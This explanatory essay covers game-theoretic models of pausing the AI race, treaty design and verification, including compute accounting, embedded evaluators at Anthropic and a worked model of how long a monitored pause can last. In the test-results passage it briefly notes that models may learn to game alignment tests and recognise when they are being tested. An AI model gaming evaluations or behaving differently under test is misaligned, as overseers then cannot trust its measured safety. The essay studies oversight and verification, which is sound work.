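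When trust is moderate, faster detection can make firms less likely to stop. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection makes early stopping possible again. These effects make Geoffrey Irving's proposal for a pause that the lab can reverse look better, because the lab can still threaten to resume.

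### Could companies do this without a government?

John Schulman wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like labs to begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic's training delay will last until at least January. Rivals can see and match a step like this, and if they don't, Anthropic can speed up again.

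Fudenberg and Koh's September paper supports this view more than most models of the race do. It shows that two firms that care only about profit can slow down to a safe pace with no contract, fine or regulator. But they have to believe that the risk is high enough, see each other's progress, expect each other to slow down, and start slowing down before their capabilities are too far ahead of safety.

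A government may still want firms to slow down when they wouldn't choose to. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. In the example above, they race at a yearly risk of 5 percent, which most of the public would find unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace at lower risks if they also counted some of the harm to society.

Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe either. At intermediate risk, if profits grow fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. The table's figures for risks of 11 and 15 percent satisfy the conditions for this equilibrium. Both firms would be keeping their agreement while exposing the public to a danger that pacing avoids.

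### Why broad treaties tend to be shallow

The September model has only two firms. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that agreements to cooperate fully can survive between two players even if they are free to renegotiate after a breach, but may not survive among three or more.

A simple example shows how participation in a treaty can collapse. Suppose each of ten countries can take a precaution that costs it 2.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country would take the precaution alone, but if all ten did, each would gain a net 7.5. Now suppose the countries that sign a treaty take the precaution whenever doing so benefits them as a group.

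Three signatories are enough, since each then gains 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would stop cooperating, so all three stay. A fourth country gets 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so the treaty has three members out of ten. If the benefit rises to 1.5, two signatories are enough and the treaty shrinks to two, even though full cooperation would now be worth 12.5 to each country. Barrett similarly finds that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains. His earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), concludes from two models that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

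Countries can usually leave a treaty after giving notice, so Barrett thinks the main difficulty is keeping them in. The most tempting breach is to act as if one had never signed, so a punishment that deters countries from leaving will also deter smaller breaches. But the more a treaty requires, the harsher the punishment has to be, and harsh punishments usually hurt the countries that impose them. A good record of compliance may therefore only mean that a treaty requires little. Negotiators can get deep cuts from a few countries or shallow cuts from many, but they struggle to get deep cuts from everyone.

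The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was better enforced than the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Montreal's members threatened to restrict trade with countries outside the agreement. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without the restrictions, production would have moved to those countries. When Russia threatened not to comply, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough. Kyoto's negotiators spent their effort on emission limits and gave little thought to enforcement. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) later proposed splitting the climate problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

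### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Amodei's ranking of possible agreements with authoritarian governments fits Barrett's theory quite well. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. The more an agreement would slow a country down, the more that country gains by staying out.

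AI agreements have a big advantage over climate agreements because few countries can build the most advanced systems. If only the United States and China matter, the easier two-player theory applies. Restrictions on chip sales might also play the role that trade restrictions did in the Montreal Protocol. A country that refuses to sell chips to a country outside the agreement loses revenue but slows a competitor, so it may be willing to carry out the threat.

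AI is harder than climate in other ways, because a single country that stays out of an AI treaty could win the race or cause the catastrophe by itself. A country that stays out of a climate treaty only adds its own emissions to the total. A deep AI agreement among a few countries is therefore useful only while nobody outside it can catch up. Berkowitz reports that Amodei accepts this limit for democracies, writing that they can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. A breach of an AI treaty might also be decisive, whereas countries have years to respond to a breach of a climate treaty.

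Uncertainty about where the danger begins may be an even bigger obstacle. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) finds that treaties can easily keep countries below a catastrophic threshold if everyone knows where it is and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. This result holds even if countries don't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but coordination normally collapses if they don't know where the threshold lies. An experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) supports the theory.

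A known threshold makes every country's restraint essential. Suppose everyone knows that disaster strikes as soon as total development passes 100 units, and the total is now 100. Any country that adds one more unit causes the disaster, so none does. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 150, one more unit adds only a 2 percent risk, and each country may decide that the advantage is worth that risk. If ten countries each add a unit for this reason, the total risk is 20 percent.

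Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's September model can always see the safety threshold. Nobody can yet measure such a threshold for real AI systems, and Anthropic's struggle to interpret its own tests for biological risk suggests that measuring one won't be easy. Developers who want a self-enforcing agreement may therefore gain as much from a shared, trusted test of danger as from a stronger threat to retaliate.

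## Verification and the probability of being caught

Fines, conditional pauses and threats of retaliation fail if nobody notices a breach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) defines verification broadly as anything that gives one party good reason to be more confident that another is keeping to agreed rules.

Verification can deter cheating by providing the detection probability *q* that a penalty needs to be effective. It can also reassure a developer that would be careful if it trusted its rival. In the stag hunt, Column thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Row is careful, but needs to be 75 percent sure before it will play Safe. Suppose an inspector examines Row's plans before Column chooses, always clears a careful developer and catches half of the ruthless ones. A clean report then raises Column's estimate to 75 percent, so Column plays Safe and nobody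 has to pay a fine.

Verification carries no penalty by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a perfect inspector reports that Row is playing Safe, Column learns only that it can get 8 by playing Fast.

False alarms weaken both effects. If the same inspector also wrongly accuses one careful developer in five, a clean report raises Column's trust to only 71 percent, and Column still races. The fine needed to make Safe dominant rises from 6 to 10 because careful developers sometimes pay it too.

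### What can an inspector measure?

An agreement to play Safe has to name something that an inspector can check. The table compares five candidates.

| What the rule covers | What an inspector can check | How a developer could comply without becoming much safer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Invoices and payroll | Relabel product work as safety work |
| Safety staff | Headcount and job descriptions | Change job titles, or give the team no power to delay a release |
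| Share of computing power for safety | Records of which jobs ran on which chips | Favour experiments that also improve the product |
| Test results | Scores on agreed tests | Train the model to do well on those tests |
| Limits on training | Number of chips, electricity use, dates | Make progress through better algorithms and data |

Suppose a law requires a developer with a research budget of 100 to spend 20 on safety. The developer already spends 5 on safety research and 12 on making its model follow customers' instructions more reliably. If it counts both as safety spending, it has to add only 3 to reach 20, and its spending on safety research rises from 5 to at most 8. An auditor would find this hard to challenge, because some work on following instructions does make models safer.

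Test results are closer to what matters, but they are hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

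Speed may be easier to check than safety. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and an inspector can check both against a limit without judging whether the resulting model is dangerous.

This advantage mostly disappears if the rule limits progress itself. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the result of an eleven-week study by METR, an evaluation nonprofit, of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's main capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If an agreement had capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic's lawyers and its rivals could each have found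 a figure to support their case.

### Reviews from outside and evaluators inside

The cheapest kind of audit is for an outsider to read a company's own account of its risks. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a survey's sample size and questions. A reviewer can expose a weak argument but can't easily discover what the company left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it didn't use it.

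The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September 2026 are supposed to see much more. Their job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

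Anthropic has started to carry out the promise. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

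On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

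METR's study of Anthropic's progress gives an idea of how much work access to a developer's internal data takes and what it can establish. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included the computing power used for each kind of training and the scores of unreleased models.

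METR found that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but hadn't yet doubled the pace. In a private version of the report, it added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival that had read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

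Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. These objections are serious if METR is meant to act as a regulator, but less so if its job is to inform others, who would notice if Anthropic ended METR's access. But Anthropic could end it just before doing something it wanted to hide. That would be harder if federal law required the access, as Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

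Evaluators can reassure rivals only if several companies let them in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a small precedent by taking part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities suggests that evaluators would also need permission to tell rivals how far each company has got.

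### Counting chips and checking research

*Compute accounting* means keeping track of AI chips and what they do. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause between the United States and China depends on it. Under the plan, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited centres. Software could also help classify what declared chips are doing from their power draw and memory use, although Scher thinks most realistic limits on research would be hard to enforce this way.

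Chip counts can show that a known data centre isn't training a large model, but they don't cover undeclared chips, and research may not need many of those. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, some of the most important ideas show their value only in large experiments, which are easier to detect.

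Scher's study therefore covers more than chips. It lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with limits on AI research, but does not settle which research a treaty should ban. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organizations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best. Governments could introduce rewards for whistleblowers fairly easily. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives them 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspections may be harder to use. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection at short notice at any site in any member country, but none ever has.

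For declared organizations, he favours AI systems that review code and monitor how people use models. Human auditors could also work there full-time, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper option is to require several employees to sign statements that no banned research is under way, though a competent cheat could easily get round this.

Some verification methods cover each other's gaps. A country might develop a new training method in a small secret data centre, but it would then want to use the method on its largest clusters, which inspectors probably monitor. The inspectors could catch the country by checking the training code there for unfamiliar methods. They would still miss a country that both developed and used the method in secret.

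Combining weak methods can also raise *q* a good deal. If three independent methods each have a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a project that hides well from one method is likely to hide well from the others.

Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and better AI will make it worse. At present a secret project needs both chips and people with rare skills. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have relevant skills, which is few enough to watch. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips, and it will have fewer employees who might report it.

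### How long can a verified pause last?

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much monitoring a pause needs and whether the participants would pay for it. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research, and inspectors look for secret work.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, while the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors expose the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.

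1. If *q* is the chance of exposure in time, a cheat expects *q* + 3.2(1 − *q*). That is no more than the 2.5 from pausing when *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.
2. Inspectors may find a secret programme at any moment. If they make *m* findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32 percent within 12 months, *m* has to be about 0.032.
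3. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, which comes to 0.86. The pause is worth 1.5 more than the race, so both countries are willing to pay.
4. The most they would pay for is an *m* of 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate it takes 6.9 months to reach a 32 percent chance of exposure.

Both countries can therefore keep the pause going as long as the response window is at least 6.9 months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, so the leader has 12 months to respond. (Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to the leader.)

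The leader's time to respond then shrinks, because both countries keep adding chips. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause has four times as many chips as one that starts on the first day. It makes the same progress in 8.6 months instead of 12, and a programme that starts after two years would need only 5.7. The time to respond falls below 6.9 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months, although the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

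The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The country that finds a breach needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
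| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the pause holds for nearly the full 36 months. Gan's calculation stops at month 31.8 because after that a secret programme no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends. Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, which raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain from cheating and is willing to pay more for inspections.

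These dates are illustrative, because Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also chosen. The example assumes that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If it instead used the 80 percent from his simulation of a race, along with that simulation's much lower risk for a pause, the countries could sustain the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume racing, so its threat to restart the race isn't credible. The reason the window shrinks is much better supported than any particular date.

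Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. But in his simulation, a follower that overtakes the leader still finishes second if the leader restarts on schedule.

In this model, a surprisingly low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it, which limits how reassuring the inspections are. Raising the chance of detection to just 50 percent would lower each country's payoff by 1.56 at the start of the pause, more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. A 32 percent chance may satisfy a government that trusts its rival to weigh the odds as Gan does, but probably not one that fears a reckless rival. Even with inspections, both countries racing is still an equilibrium.

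The model may be less encouraging for rival companies, because they are often closer together in the race than the two countries in the main example. A follower with the leader's computing power needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. However, companies in the same country have a regulator that could fine them, unlike the countries in Gan's model.

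### Does transparency give secrets away?

According to Gan's summary, Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure a rival that a country is complying can threaten that country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a new model may also learn how to build one, or where the country is vulnerable.

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so it leaves out the secrets a country could lose by opening up to inspectors. Suppose we add this loss to his example and set it at 0.3 for each country, whether or not anyone cheats. The countries can then sustain the pause for about 12 months instead of 18.9. If the loss is above 0.64, they won't agree to a pause at all. Leaks could also shorten the response window, since the follower in his example initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that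 spreads from the leader.

The same conflict has already affected METR's work at Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic gives details of computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. A rival would need those details to check for itself whether Anthropic was keeping to a limit on training.

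Attackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

One way to reduce the conflict is to have inspectors pass on only a verdict. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could read a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, without showing the code to a human inspector. The other side would have to be sure that the reviewer saw all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked or tampered with it.

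METR's arrangement uses people in a similar role. METR can publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and Cotra, who works there, warns that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without necessarily showing it to competitors.

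An agreement can also limit things that can be checked without revealing much. A rival learns much less from knowing how many chips a company is using, or when a training run stopped, than from reading its code. This is another advantage of limiting speed instead of requiring a level of safety, though governments may consider even the size and location of a data centre sensitive.
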